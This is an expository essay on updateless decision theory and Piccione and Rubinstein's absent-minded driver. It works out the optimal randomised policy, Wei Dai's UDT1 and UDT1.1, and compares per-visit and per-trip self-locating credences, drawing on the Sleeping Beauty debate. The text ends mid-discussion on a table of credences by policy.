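# Updateless decision theory and the absent-minded driver: choosing by policy and what credences are still for

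## The driver's problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. On most accounts, the agent observes its situation, revises its probabilities to fit, and takes the act with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy, or rule for choosing, that it would have wanted to adopt at the start. It judges policies by its prior probabilities, without first revising them on what it observes.

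Often the difference does not matter. In the standard decision problems of game theory, if an agent never forgets anything, the plan that was best at the start is still best at every later step. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) cite this as a well-known result in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, then ask what happens when the agent does forget. Their main example is the absent-minded driver.

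### The trip home

A man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits he cannot turn back, and he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he is at one of them he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this about himself while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out any outside aid to memory, so he cannot stick a note on the dashboard as he passes the first exit. (Anyone who doubts that a man could lose count after one exit can take up their suggestion and make it the 17th.)

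X is the first intersection and Y is the second. A *policy* is a rule, fixed before the trip, that gives an action for each possible observation. "Exit if the exit sign is lit, and continue if it is dark" would be a policy. The driver observes the same thing at X and Y, so his policy can contain only one instruction, which he follows at both. The instruction may involve chance, such as tossing a coin at each intersection, and p is the probability of continuing, which is the same at X and Y. Piccione and Rubinstein first tell the story without chance, which leaves only the policies of always exiting (p = 0) and always continuing (p = 1).

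| At X | At Y | Payoff | Deterministic policy that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | never arrives | 0 | always exit |
| Continue | Exit | 4 | none |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | always continue |

To get home he would have to continue at X and exit at Y, and no deterministic policy lets him do that. So he compares the two deterministic policies he has by their *ex ante value*, the expected payoff calculated before the trip. (A lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise has an ex ante value of 2, whatever the outcome.) Always exiting has an ex ante value of 0 and always continuing has an ex ante value of 1, so he decides to continue at every intersection and sets off for the motel. If he may randomise, he can do better than 1, but Piccione and Rubinstein show that this does not remove the problem he is about to face.

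### What goes wrong at the intersection

The driver comes to an intersection and reconsiders what to do. Following his reasoning requires the idea of a *credence*, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 1/2 in rain. Most credences are about what the world is like, but a *self-locating credence* is about where or when the believer is. For example, a woman who wakes in a dark room may know everything that will happen that night, hour by hour, and still not know whether it is one o'clock or two.

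The driver has a self-locating credence about being at X. He has decided to continue every time, so he will pass through both intersections tonight, and nothing he sees favours one over the other. He therefore gives X a credence of 1/2 and Y a credence of 1/2. Now he compares his options:

- If he exits here, he gets 0 if this is X and 4 if this is Y, so exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.
- If he continues, as planned, he ends up at the motel wherever he is now, so continuing is worth 1.

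Exiting looks twice as good as the plan. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he was already certain that he would reach an intersection that looked just like this one. His preferences have not changed either.

Now suppose he had planned to exit every time. Then the intersection in front of him must be X, because he would never have got past X to reach another. Exiting here gives him 0, but continuing just this once and exiting at the next intersection as planned would take him home for 4. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) goes through this version of the case and treats problems of this kind in general. So whichever deterministic policy he chose at the bar, he finds a reason at the intersection to do the opposite.

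Piccione and Rubinstein also notice that his reasoning can be circular. Suppose the driver planned to continue but has just decided to exit. He may then reflect that he would have made the same decision at the first intersection, so he must be at X and had better continue. But once he expects to continue at every intersection, he again thinks that he may well be at Y. If he did act on the comparison of 2 with 1, he would exit at X, where the calculation comes out the same, and end up in the disastrous area with 0 instead of the expected 2.

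People can abandon good plans because their preferences change or because they learn something new. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the theory, gives the example of someone who wants in the evening to get up early but, when the alarm rings, cares more about a few more minutes of sleep. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither explanation fits the driver, and that the only thing that happens between his planning and his acting is that he arrives at the very place the plan was for. They trace the conflict to two principles that both seem harmless. The first, which keeps the driver on the road, is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again before carrying it out unless his information or preferences have changed. The second, which leads him to exit, is that one should always do what has the highest expected payoff given one's current beliefs.

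Not everyone accepts that this is a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, grant that the considerations in the bar differ from those at the intersection but deny that they are inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the difficulty to how the problem is set up, and argues that one can and should describe decision problems so that no path contains two decision points the agent cannot tell apart. That would remove the difficulty from the description, but it would not obviously help a driver who really cannot tell which intersection he is at.

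### Forgetting, and forgetting on the same path

Theorists group decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into *information sets*. The agent knows which set he is in but not which point within it. X and Y form one such set.

An agent has *imperfect recall* when he loses information he had earlier. For example, a woman may be unable to remember at noon whether she locked her front door that morning. Piccione and Rubinstein define recall using the sequence of information sets the agent has met, including the current one, and the actions he has taken to reach each decision point. Recall is perfect if all points in the same information set have the same sequence, and imperfect otherwise. The driver has imperfect recall because X and Y are in the same information set, but his sequence is "intersection" at X and "intersection, continue, intersection" at Y.

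*Absent-mindedness* is a special case of imperfect recall, in which the agent cannot distinguish two decision points that lie on the same path. A patient who stands at the medicine cabinet and cannot tell whether this is his first or second visit of the evening is absent-minded, because he may stand there twice in one evening with the same thoughts. The woman at noon is not absent-minded, because locking the door and leaving it open belong to two different ways her day might have gone, and she lives through only one of them.

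The condition need not involve a bad memory. A driver might remember every intersection so far perfectly and still fail to work out that the next one is the 17th. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention the mathematician Isbell's 1957 reading, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act one after another. If the organisation has to keep their instructions simple, or if the agents cannot talk to each other, it may have to give them all the same instruction. It is then in the driver's position, although nobody has forgotten anything.

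### Two ways to judge an act

When the driver worked out that exiting was worth 2, he assumed that if he is at Y, he continued at X, and that exiting now would not change that. A follower of *causal decision theory* (CDT) reasons this way. Under CDT, one should choose an act by what it causes. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act causally and not merely as a matter of evidence. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose an act by what one would expect to happen on learning that one does it.

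The usual example is a pair of prisoners in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither informs than if both do. If the prisoners are twins who nearly always think alike, each should still inform on the causal view, because neither can affect what the other does, but on the evidential view each should keep quiet, because doing so is a strong sign that the other twin will too.

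The driver's twin is himself at the other intersection. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the rule for a causal driver: he can change what he does now, but he assumes that he followed his policy on earlier arrivals and will follow it on later ones. An evidential driver would take a decision to exit as a sign that he exits at either intersection. He would conclude that he has never passed X, so he must be at X now, where exiting gets him 0. If he can choose only between the two deterministic policies, he therefore stays with the plan. Once he can randomise, the evidential answer is less simple because it depends on how he forms his credences.

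Absent-mindedness makes this disagreement possible. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that in single-player games without it, CDT and EDT coincide, and so do the two main methods of forming credences about where one is. In these games, an agent reaches each information set at most once, so there is no other act at the same set for CDT to hold fixed or for EDT to draw conclusions about.

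CDT and EDT agents both choose using the beliefs they have when they act, but a UDT driver does not. In a September 2009 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai observes that in problems like this one UDT is essentially equivalent to making the best choice at the planning stage. In the bar, the driver picks the policy with the highest ex ante value. At each intersection, he remembers that policy or works it out again, and follows it.

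### Sleeping Beauty

The two methods of forming credences come from a separate puzzle, known as Sleeping Beauty. In Elga's (2000) version, from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? One answer is 1/2, since the coin is fair and she always knew that the researchers would wake her. The other, which Elga defends, is 1/3, since over many repetitions about a third of all wakings follow heads. The dispute is still open, though Ackermans (2026), who also argues for 1/3 in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that most published positions favor that answer.

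One of the examples in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, and the two answers to that problem correspond to two ways of counting the driver's visits to intersections. He can give every visit equal weight, as defenders of 1/3 do with wakings, or he can give each trip its ordinary probability and split it evenly among that trip's visits. This report calls the results per-visit credence and per-trip credence. They are equal for a driver who always continues, because every trip then includes one visit to X and one to Y, so both methods give him credence 1/2 that he is at X. The argument that exiting is worth 2 therefore works with either credence, and winning the Sleeping Beauty debate would not be enough to refute it.

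A UDT driver can ignore the argument because he never asks where he is. In the discussion under his post, Wei Dai remarked that UDT works but makes no use of the probability of being at X, which he found not very satisfying as an account of belief. The driver at the intersection does seem to have some opinion about where he is, and a passenger could ask him for it or offer him a bet on it. Once he has fixed his policy, do his probabilities still match frequencies, such as the share of his intersection visits that are at X? If so, what are they for, since they no longer decide whether he turns off?

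## Finding the best policy before the trip

A UDT driver settles what to do with one calculation, which he can do in the bar with a pencil. The same four steps work for any problem in which the agent knows all the ways that events could unfold:

1. List every possible history, from start to finish.
2. Mark each point in each history where the agent applies his rule.
3. Write the probability of each history as a function of the rule, multiply it by that history's payoff, and add up the results. The sum is the rule's ex ante value.
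4. Choose the rule with the highest sum.

The second step is easy to skip, but it matters for the driver, whose single rule applies at both X and Y.

### The best probability of continuing

The driver's trip has three possible histories. He exits at X with probability 1 − p, for a payoff of 0. He continues at X and exits at Y with probability p(1 − p), for 4. He continues at both with probability p², for 1. If V(p) is the ex ante value of continuing with probability p, then

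V(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

*Absent-Minded Driver*, an article on the math explanation site Arbital, finds the maximum by setting the derivative, 4 − 6p, equal to 0, which gives p = 2/3 and a value of 4/3. Readers without calculus can rewrite 4p − 3p² as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², which is largest when the squared term is 0, at p = 2/3.

A driver with an ordinary die can carry out this policy by rolling it at each intersection and exiting on a 1 or a 2. Two rolls have 36 equally likely results (if he exits at X, he doesn't need the second roll, but counting it doesn't change the probabilities). The table shows how many of these results lead to each outcome, depending on how many faces of the die mean "exit".

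| Faces that mean "exit" | p | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| one | 5/6 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| two | 2/3 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.33 |
| three | 1/2 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1.25 |
| four | 1/3 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| five | 1/6 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| six | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using three exit faces is equivalent to tossing a coin at each intersection, which Piccione and Rubinstein mention as a simple improvement on the deterministic policies. Its expected payoff is 1.25, and it gets the driver home more often than any other policy, in 9 cases out of 36. But it takes him to the disastrous area in 18. With two exit faces, he gets home in one fewer case and reaches the disastrous area in six fewer, and all seven of those cases end at the motel instead. This change raises the expected payoff and gives the best policy, although it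 gets him home in only 8 cases out of 36.

Some papers give the probability of exiting instead of continuing, and confusing the two would lower the driver's average payoff. If he exited with probability 2/3, he would average 1, the same as if he never exited.

The answer of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. Suppose home is worth h, the motel is worth m, and the disastrous area is still worth 0. Then V(p) = hp − (h − m)p², which is highest at p = h / (2(h − m)) as long as home is worth at least twice as much as the motel. With h = 4 and m = 1, this is 2/3. If the motel were worth 2 instead, the formula would give p = 1, and he should drive on every time without rolling a die.

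### Why a random rule can beat a fixed one

Rolling a die can sometimes improve a decision, even though mixing a worse action with a better one would normally do harm. Piccione and Rubinstein explain this exception by distinguishing two ways to randomise.

The driver could toss a coin once, in the bar, to choose between always exiting and always continuing. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. Its value is an average of 0 and 1, so it can never do better than always continuing. He could instead randomise separately at each intersection. This is called a *behavioural strategy*, and unlike the mixed strategy, it gives him some chance of getting home.

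Isbell proved in 1957 that, in decision problems with a single agent, fresh randomising can be strictly better than every deterministic policy only if the agent is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein include a proof. (Against an opponent, there can be other reasons to be unpredictable.) An agent who is not absent-minded passes through each information set at most once on any path. If we hold his behaviour everywhere else fixed, his expected payoff is therefore an average of what he would expect from always taking each action at that set, weighted by the probability that he takes it. An average cannot be higher than its highest member, so he loses nothing by always taking the best action. Repeating this for each information set in turn gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original random one.

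The first step of this argument fails for the driver. He may use p twice on one trip, so V(p) contains p² and its graph is a curve. Unlike a straight line, which is always highest at one of its ends, a curve can be highest in between.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse. In any problem with absent-mindedness, we can choose payoffs that make randomising strictly better. They find a history in which the agent takes different actions at two points he cannot tell apart, then make that history worth 1 and all others worth 0. For the driver, only getting home is then worth anything, so both deterministic policies are worth 0, while tossing a coin at each intersection is worth 1/4. With other payoffs, randomising may be useless. If the motel is worth 2, for example, the driver is just as absent-minded but gains nothing by randomising.

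### The driver as a program

Wei Dai designed UDT with artificial agents in mind, and in *The Absent-Minded Driver* he writes the whole trip as a short computer program. He calls it a *world program*, since it describes what happens in the world, including what the agent does. Wherever the agent has to choose, the world program calls S, the agent's decision procedure.

The driver's world program starts with two random inputs, i and j. It first runs S on i. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0 and the program ends. Otherwise it runs S on j, and the payoff is 4 if S now returns "exit" and 1 if it does not. S always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes only from i and j, which represent the die rolls at X and Y. S calculates that the average payoff over all values of i and j is highest if it returns "exit" for one third of the possible inputs. To model a driver who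 cannot randomise, Wei Dai removes i and j. Both calls to S must then give the same answer, which leaves only the two deterministic policies.

The probabilities in the world program and the formula for V(p) are about whole trips as seen from the start. For example, p is the probability that the driver will reach Y at some time tonight. Neither the program nor the formula contains his credence, when he is at an intersection, about whether it is X or Y. V(p) is highest at 2/3 whatever that credence is, and even if he has none.

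Wei Dai thought this was a weakness in UDT as an account of belief, but a reader replied under his post that the driver could not have used the credence anyway. The probability that the driver is at X depends on his policy, so he has to choose a policy before he can work out that probability.

### From choosing actions to choosing mappings

In Wei Dai's solution, S exits on a third of its inputs, and any third works equally well. With a die, the driver could exit on 1 and 2, on 3 and 5, or on any of the other thirteen pairs of faces. He has to settle on one pair, and the first version of UDT did not guarantee that he would.

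That version, now known as UDT1, waits for an input and then looks for the best action to take on it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal definition. In slightly different notation, the value of taking action a on input s is

EU(s, a) = the sum, over all histories h, of M(s, a, h) × U(h).

U(h) is the payoff of history h. M(s, a, h) is the probability that the agent assigns to h on the supposition that its procedure returns a when it receives s. McAllister follows Wei Dai in calling M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and notes that Wei Dai does not specify how it works. UDT1 is already updateless, because the agent does not use s to rule out histories in which it receives a different input, but it chooses an action for s alone.

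Wei Dai later found a problem with this and explained it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In the discussion under *UDT1.01*, a later post on making the theory computable, he recalls that he had often described UDT1 as if it optimised the whole function S. UDT1 was defined to choose only the best output for one input, and he had assumed that the best function would somehow emerge from those separate choices.

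His counterexample is a game for two identical agents who want the same thing. They receive different inputs and do well only if their outputs differ. For example, one sees the number 1, the other sees 2, and each can press button A or button B. The agent who sees 1 wants to press A if the other will press B, and B if the other will press A. Nothing in the problem favours either button. If both agents break the tie in the same way, for instance by alphabetical order, they press the same button and get nothing.

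The driver can run into similar trouble with his own die. Suppose he rolls a 1 and assumes that he would continue on the other five faces. If he continues on a 1 as well, he never exits, and the policy is worth 1. If he exits on a 1, p is 5/6 and the policy is worth 1.25, so he exits. But he could reason the same way about any other roll, assuming that he would continue on every face except the one he rolled. If he does this on every roll, he always exits at X and gets 0, although each of his six decisions looked like an improvement. He could reach 4/3 with better expectations about what he would do on the other faces, but the definition of UDT1 doesn't guarantee that he has them.

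Wei Dai's correction, UDT1.1, is to choose the whole *mapping* from inputs to actions at once. In McAllister's definition, M no longer takes an input and an action. It takes a mapping f, and gives the probability of each history if the agent follows f throughout:

EU(f) = the sum, over all histories h, of M(f, h) × U(h).

The agent finds the mapping f with the highest value before it considers its input, and then looks up what f prescribes for that input. In the game with two buttons there are four mappings. Two of them give the agents different buttons, and the agents will press different buttons as long as both use the same rule to choose between those two mappings. The driver has 64 ways to assign "exit" or "continue" to the faces of his die. He can list them in a fixed order and take the first of the fifteen best. He will make the same list at X and Y, so he will choose the same assignment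 at both. If he might also see a signal about where he is, he adds an entry for each thing he could see and proceeds as before.

*UDT1.01* compares an agent acting in different situations to a team whose members all receive the same payoff. Such a team can get stuck where no member can improve the result by changing only their own action, even though everyone would gain if several changed together. UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing all the members' actions together.

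Finding the best policy in advance can take a huge amount of computation. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, with two possible observations between one choice and the next, it must plan for 1,023 possible situations. With two actions available in each, it has 2 to the power of 1,023 policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. *UDT1.01* treats this as a serious obstacle to building such an agent, and argues that progress will require assumptions about what kinds of environment the agent may face. The driver doesn't face this difficulty, because the driver's policy is a single number between 0 and 1.

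### A driver with no plan, or with doubts about it

So far, the driver has made his plan in a bar before the trip. Suppose instead that he finds himself at the wheel, in front of an intersection. He knows the road and his own forgetfulness, and UDT can still guide him even though he has never made a plan.

Wei Dai answers that an agent can recompute the best plan at an intersection instead of having to remember it. To calculate V(p), the driver needs to know the layout of the road, the payoffs, and that he will follow the same rule at both intersections. He knows all of this at X and at Y, so at either one he finds that the best p is 2/3. Under UDT, he should choose the policy that was best "before the trip", which means using the probabilities he had then, and he can do that at any time.

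He can therefore find the plan, but someone may still ask why he should follow it. V(p) is the value of a whole trip, and he is no longer at the start. If he is at Y, he has already passed the disastrous exit. When his present beliefs seem to favour another action, it can look irrational to follow the plan just because it was a good one to make.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, chs. 7 and 8)* has useful terms for this conflict. Roughly, a plan is *rationally choosable* if an agent who could choose a plan in advance, and was sure of following it, could rationally choose this one. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each point of choice, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. According to the principle of dynamic consistency, a plan has one of these properties if and only if it has the other. Continuing with probability 2/3 is clearly choosable, but the doubter denies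 that it is implementable. A defender of UDT replies that an act is rational because it belongs to the best policy, so a plan can never have one property without the other, but the doubter will object that this reply assumes what it was supposed to prove.

A better reply is that the driver can't tell X from Y, so anything that persuades him to exit at Y would already have persuaded him at X. Giving in to the doubt is therefore also a policy, with its own value of p, and every p other than 2/3 has a lower ex ante value. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they call commitment to the best ex ante policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". According to Arbital, followers of UDT and related theories find it strange to suppose that the reasonable answer could differ from the optimal policy.

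A causal decision theorist may accept all this about policies and still insist that the driver is choosing a single act. Aumann, Hart and Perry take that approach. The best policy passes their test of "action-optimality", but in some problems worse policies pass too.

One can also follow the plan without accepting UDT as a theory of rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such advice rests on a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. This account fits a driver who made his plan in the bar and feels bound by it better than it fits one who came to his senses at the wheel. The second driver has no past self who planned anything, yet 2/3 is still his best policy.

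The objection has more force when the agent has learned something since the start. *UDT1.01* describes the standard example, counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary and almost infallible predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 more than refusing, so UDT recommends it. Once the coin has landed tails, you know that paying will get you nothing, whereas the driver at his intersection knows nothing that he did not know in the bar. A person could therefore consistently advise the driver to follow his plan and advise you not to pay.

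## Working out the credence at an intersection and checking it against frequencies

A passenger wakes as the car reaches an intersection and asks the driver how likely it is that this is the first one. A UDT driver doesn't need the answer to carry out his policy, but he can work it out because he knows the road and knows that he continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection.

### Nine hundred trips

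Suppose he makes the trip 900 times, and each outcome comes up exactly as often as its probability predicts.

| What happens | Trips | Visits to X | Visits to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at X (disastrous area) | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Exits at Y (home) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Continues at both (motel) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 900 | 600 |

He makes 1,500 visits to intersections, and 900 of them are to X. If he said "this is X" on every visit, he would be right 60% of the time, so his per-visit credence in being at X is 3/5. More generally, if he continues with probability p, each trip includes one visit to X and an average of p visits to Y, so the per-visit credence is 1/(1 + p).

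For the per-trip credence, each of the 900 trips has a weight of 1, split equally among its visits. The 300 trips that end at the first exit include only a visit to X, so all their weight goes to X. The other 600 include visits to both X and Y, so 300 units go to each. X has 600 of the 900 units in total, so the per-trip credence in X is 2/3. For any p, it is (1 − p) + p/2, or 1 − p/2.

Both 3/5 and 2/3 are frequencies, but only 3/5 is the share of visits on which "this is X" would be true. If a camera took one photograph at each visit, a photograph drawn at random from all 1,500 would have a 3/5 chance of showing X. If we instead picked a trip at random and then drew one of its photographs at random, the chance would be 2/3.

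A commenter called Measure checked this by simulation in the discussion under dadadarren's *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021). With p = 4/9, the driver made 9/13 of his decisions at X, as 1/(1 + p) predicts. The per-trip formula gives 7/9.

The per-trip credence is higher than the per-visit credence by p(1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). The gap is zero if the driver always exits or always continues, and it is never more than about 0.09. The gap between the two methods is larger for credences about how the die will land.

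### Two definitions of a reasonable belief

Piccione and Rubinstein define both kinds of credence for decision problems in general. They call a belief *consistent* with a policy if it equals the long-run proportion of visits to the information set that are visits to the point in question, for someone who faces the problem again and again and always follows the policy. If R(h) is the probability of reaching decision point h at some time during the trip, then

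consistent credence in h = R(h) / (the sum of R over all points in the same information set).

R is 1 for X and 2/3 for Y, so the credence in X is 1 divided by 1 + 2/3, or 3/5. This looks like Bayes' formula, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the similarity is only notational. The denominator here is the average number of visits per trip, 5/3, whereas in Bayes' formula it is the probability of the evidence, which cannot be more than 1.

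A *Z-consistent* belief generalizes per-trip credence by replacing trips with complete histories, where Z is the set of complete histories. If some histories never reach the information set, one also divides by the probability of reaching it. For a driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection, the consistent credence in X is 2/3 and the Z-consistent credence is 3/4.

Piccione and Rubinstein use the first definition, but they also find the second reasonable and take no firm view on which is right. They point out that a bookmaker could exploit someone with Z-consistent beliefs, an argument about how to price bets.

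### Where each credence departs from the die

The driver has not yet rolled the die for the intersection in front of him, so he can divide his credence among four possibilities, according to which of the two intersections he is at and whether he will exit or continue.

| Possibility | Per-visit credence | Per-trip credence |
|---|---|---|
| At X, about to exit | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| At X, about to continue | 2/5 | 1/3 |
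| At Y, about to exit | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| At Y, about to continue | 4/15 | 2/9 |

Suppose the passenger sees a sign and tells the driver that this is X. Per-trip credences make exiting and continuing at X equally likely, so he must believe with probability 1/2 that he is about to exit. But he exits only if a fair die lands on 1 or 2, so in 900 trips he visits X 900 times and exits there 300 times. Per-visit credences give the correct probability of 1/3, because they assign 3/5 to being at X and 1/5 to being at X and about to exit.

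Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, accepts this consequence. He calculates that someone who counts per trip should have a credence of p/(2 − p) in continuing, given that he is at X, which is 1/2 for p = 2/3. He still thinks per-trip credence is right, because it matches a different chance: the driver knows before the trip that the die has a 1/3 chance of sending him off at the first exit. At an intersection he has no information about how that roll turns out, so Schwarz argues that his credence should still be 1/3, which is also the value in the per-trip column. The per-visit driver's credence is 1/5, because only 300 of his 1,500 visits belong to trips that end at the first exit.

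Each method therefore departs from the chances somewhere, and the question is which departure is easier to accept. The per-visit driver's credence of 1/5 is about a roll that he may already have made. If he is at Y, that roll must have come up "continue", so he has some reason to treat it differently from a roll that is certainly still to come. The per-trip driver who learns that he is at X has no such reason, because the roll is ahead of him, he knows the chance, and he has no evidence about the result. On the other hand, the driver was bound to reach an intersection however the die fell, so defenders of per-trip credence can fairly ask how reaching one could be evidence about the roll.

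The per-trip driver runs into trouble even without the passenger's sign. Adding up the rows gives him a credence of 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 that his next roll will tell him to exit, while the per-visit driver's credence is 1/3. Titelbaum found the same difficulty in Sleeping Beauty, using an example that dadadarren describes. The researchers toss the coin that decides Beauty's fate on Monday afternoon, after her first waking, and toss another on Tuesday afternoon that decides nothing. When she wakes, they ask her how likely it is that today's toss will land heads. If she divides her credence as the per-trip method requires, she must answer 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, although every toss is fair.

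### Halfing defended and attacked

Philosophers call those who answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty *halfers* and those who answer 1/3 *thirders*. Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if she then learns that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers, named after David Lewis, raise it to 2/3, and double halfers keep it at 1/2. In the driver's case, a Lewisian halfer who learns that he is at X expects to exit with probability 1/2, while a double halfer returns to 1/3. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other examples and do not always fully specify how.

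Schwarz (2025) gives the most developed recent defence of the Lewisian answer in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He judges a way of revising beliefs by how accurate it can be expected, before the revision, to make one's later beliefs. On Sunday, Beauty considers what to believe when she wakes. If only Monday mattered, she would do best to wake up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads. But in Schwarz's version of the story, if the coin lands tails, she wakes on Tuesday in exactly the same state as on Monday, so she would then be wrongly certain that it is Monday. Schwarz concludes that when one revision fixes her beliefs on two occasions, both should count equally in judging it.

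This still leaves a choice between averaging the accuracy of the two tails wakings and adding it up. Ackermans reports that averaging, which Schwarz prefers, leads to 1/2, and that adding leads to 1/3. The driver's credence depends on the same choice. If he averages over the visits of each trip, the weights for "at X, about to exit", "at X, about to continue" and "at Y" are each 1/3, and his credence in X is 2/3. If he adds, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and his credence in X is 3/5. The appeal to accuracy therefore leads back to the original disagreement, and Schwarz needs a separate reason to average. Ackermans finds it hard to see why Beauty, planning on Sunday, should care less about the accuracy of each waking just because there will be two of them.

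Schwarz concedes that the evidence Beauty has on Monday morning supports a credence of 1/3. He thinks her credence should be 1/2 anyway, because rules about how beliefs should develop over time can require her to depart from what her present evidence supports. He argues for this more generally in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), where he rejects the doctrine that belief should always be proportional to the evidence. He treats Beauty's possible memory loss as a kind of splitting, in which one state of belief has two successors, and admits in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* that he seems to be alone in thinking this is the right model. If the driver's passenger wants to know what his evidence now supports, Schwarz's concession favours 3/5.

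In June 2026, Ackermans argued against Lewisian halfing using a case in which Beauty dreams on both Monday and Tuesday, before any waking. In each dream she knows that she is dreaming and can reason as well as ever. She dreams whichever way the coin lands, so her credence in heads during the dream should be 1/2. Part of that 1/2 is her credence that it is Tuesday and the coin has landed heads, in which case nobody will wake her. When the researchers wake her, she can rule this out, but not any of the tails possibilities, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of day and coin a credence of 1/4 while dreaming, it falls to exactly 1/3.

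A halfer can object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, and that a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would have believed after a dream. If those beliefs would have been rational, it is unclear why she should not adopt them. Ackermans acknowledges that the argument depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. It does not apply to Schwarz's version, in which they erase it on Monday night only if the coin lands tails. After heads, she would remember Monday when she dreamt on Tuesday, so a dreamer without that memory could rule out that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed heads.

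Ackermans has a different objection to Schwarz. Averaging over all of Beauty's later states makes her credence depend on things that seem irrelevant to it:

- If she loses her memory on Monday night only after tails, her credence in heads is 1/2.
- If she loses it on Monday night however the coin lands, her credence is 1/3.
- If she loses it after every waking, her credence is 3/7.

These versions differ only in what she will remember on Wednesday. Likewise, the driver's credence in X would be 2/3 if he could still remember the intersection after taking the first exit, but 3/5 if he would forget it in the disastrous area as well. It is hard to believe that what he would remember in the disastrous area should affect his credence about where he is now.

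In a more extreme case, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days if the coin lands tails, and on all but the first two they immediately tell her which day it is. Averaging over the million days gives very little weight to Monday and Tuesday after tails, so on those days she should be about 99.9998% sure of heads.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over states that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in every version above, and Ackermans considers it the best available defence of Lewisian halfing. But the revised rule makes her a thirder if she dreams and a halfer if she does not. The answer also changes if she cares about the accuracy of her beliefs a little later on Monday, after she has learned what day it is. With one common measure of accuracy, the best credence in heads is then about 0.42.

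In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses a difficulty for his own account, which Kenny Easwaran raised after a talk. Treating memory loss as splitting seems to imply that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 when she wakes on Wednesday, after the experiment is over. Schwarz finds 1/2 more intuitive and looks for a way to keep it. Thirders also have to explain why Beauty's credence goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 and back to 1/2 by Wednesday.

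As Ackermans says, none of this refutes double halfing. A double halfer can drive with a per-trip credence of 2/3 and, on learning that he is at X, still expect to exit with probability 1/3. But he then has to explain why learning where he is should not change his credences in the usual way, and he still has to answer Titelbaum's question about the next roll.

### A separate credence for each policy

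As the reader who replied to Wei Dai pointed out, the driver's credence depends on his policy. This is true whichever way he counts:

| Policy | Per-visit credence in X | Per-trip credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit (p = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Continue with probability 1/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Continue with probability 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Always continue (p = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

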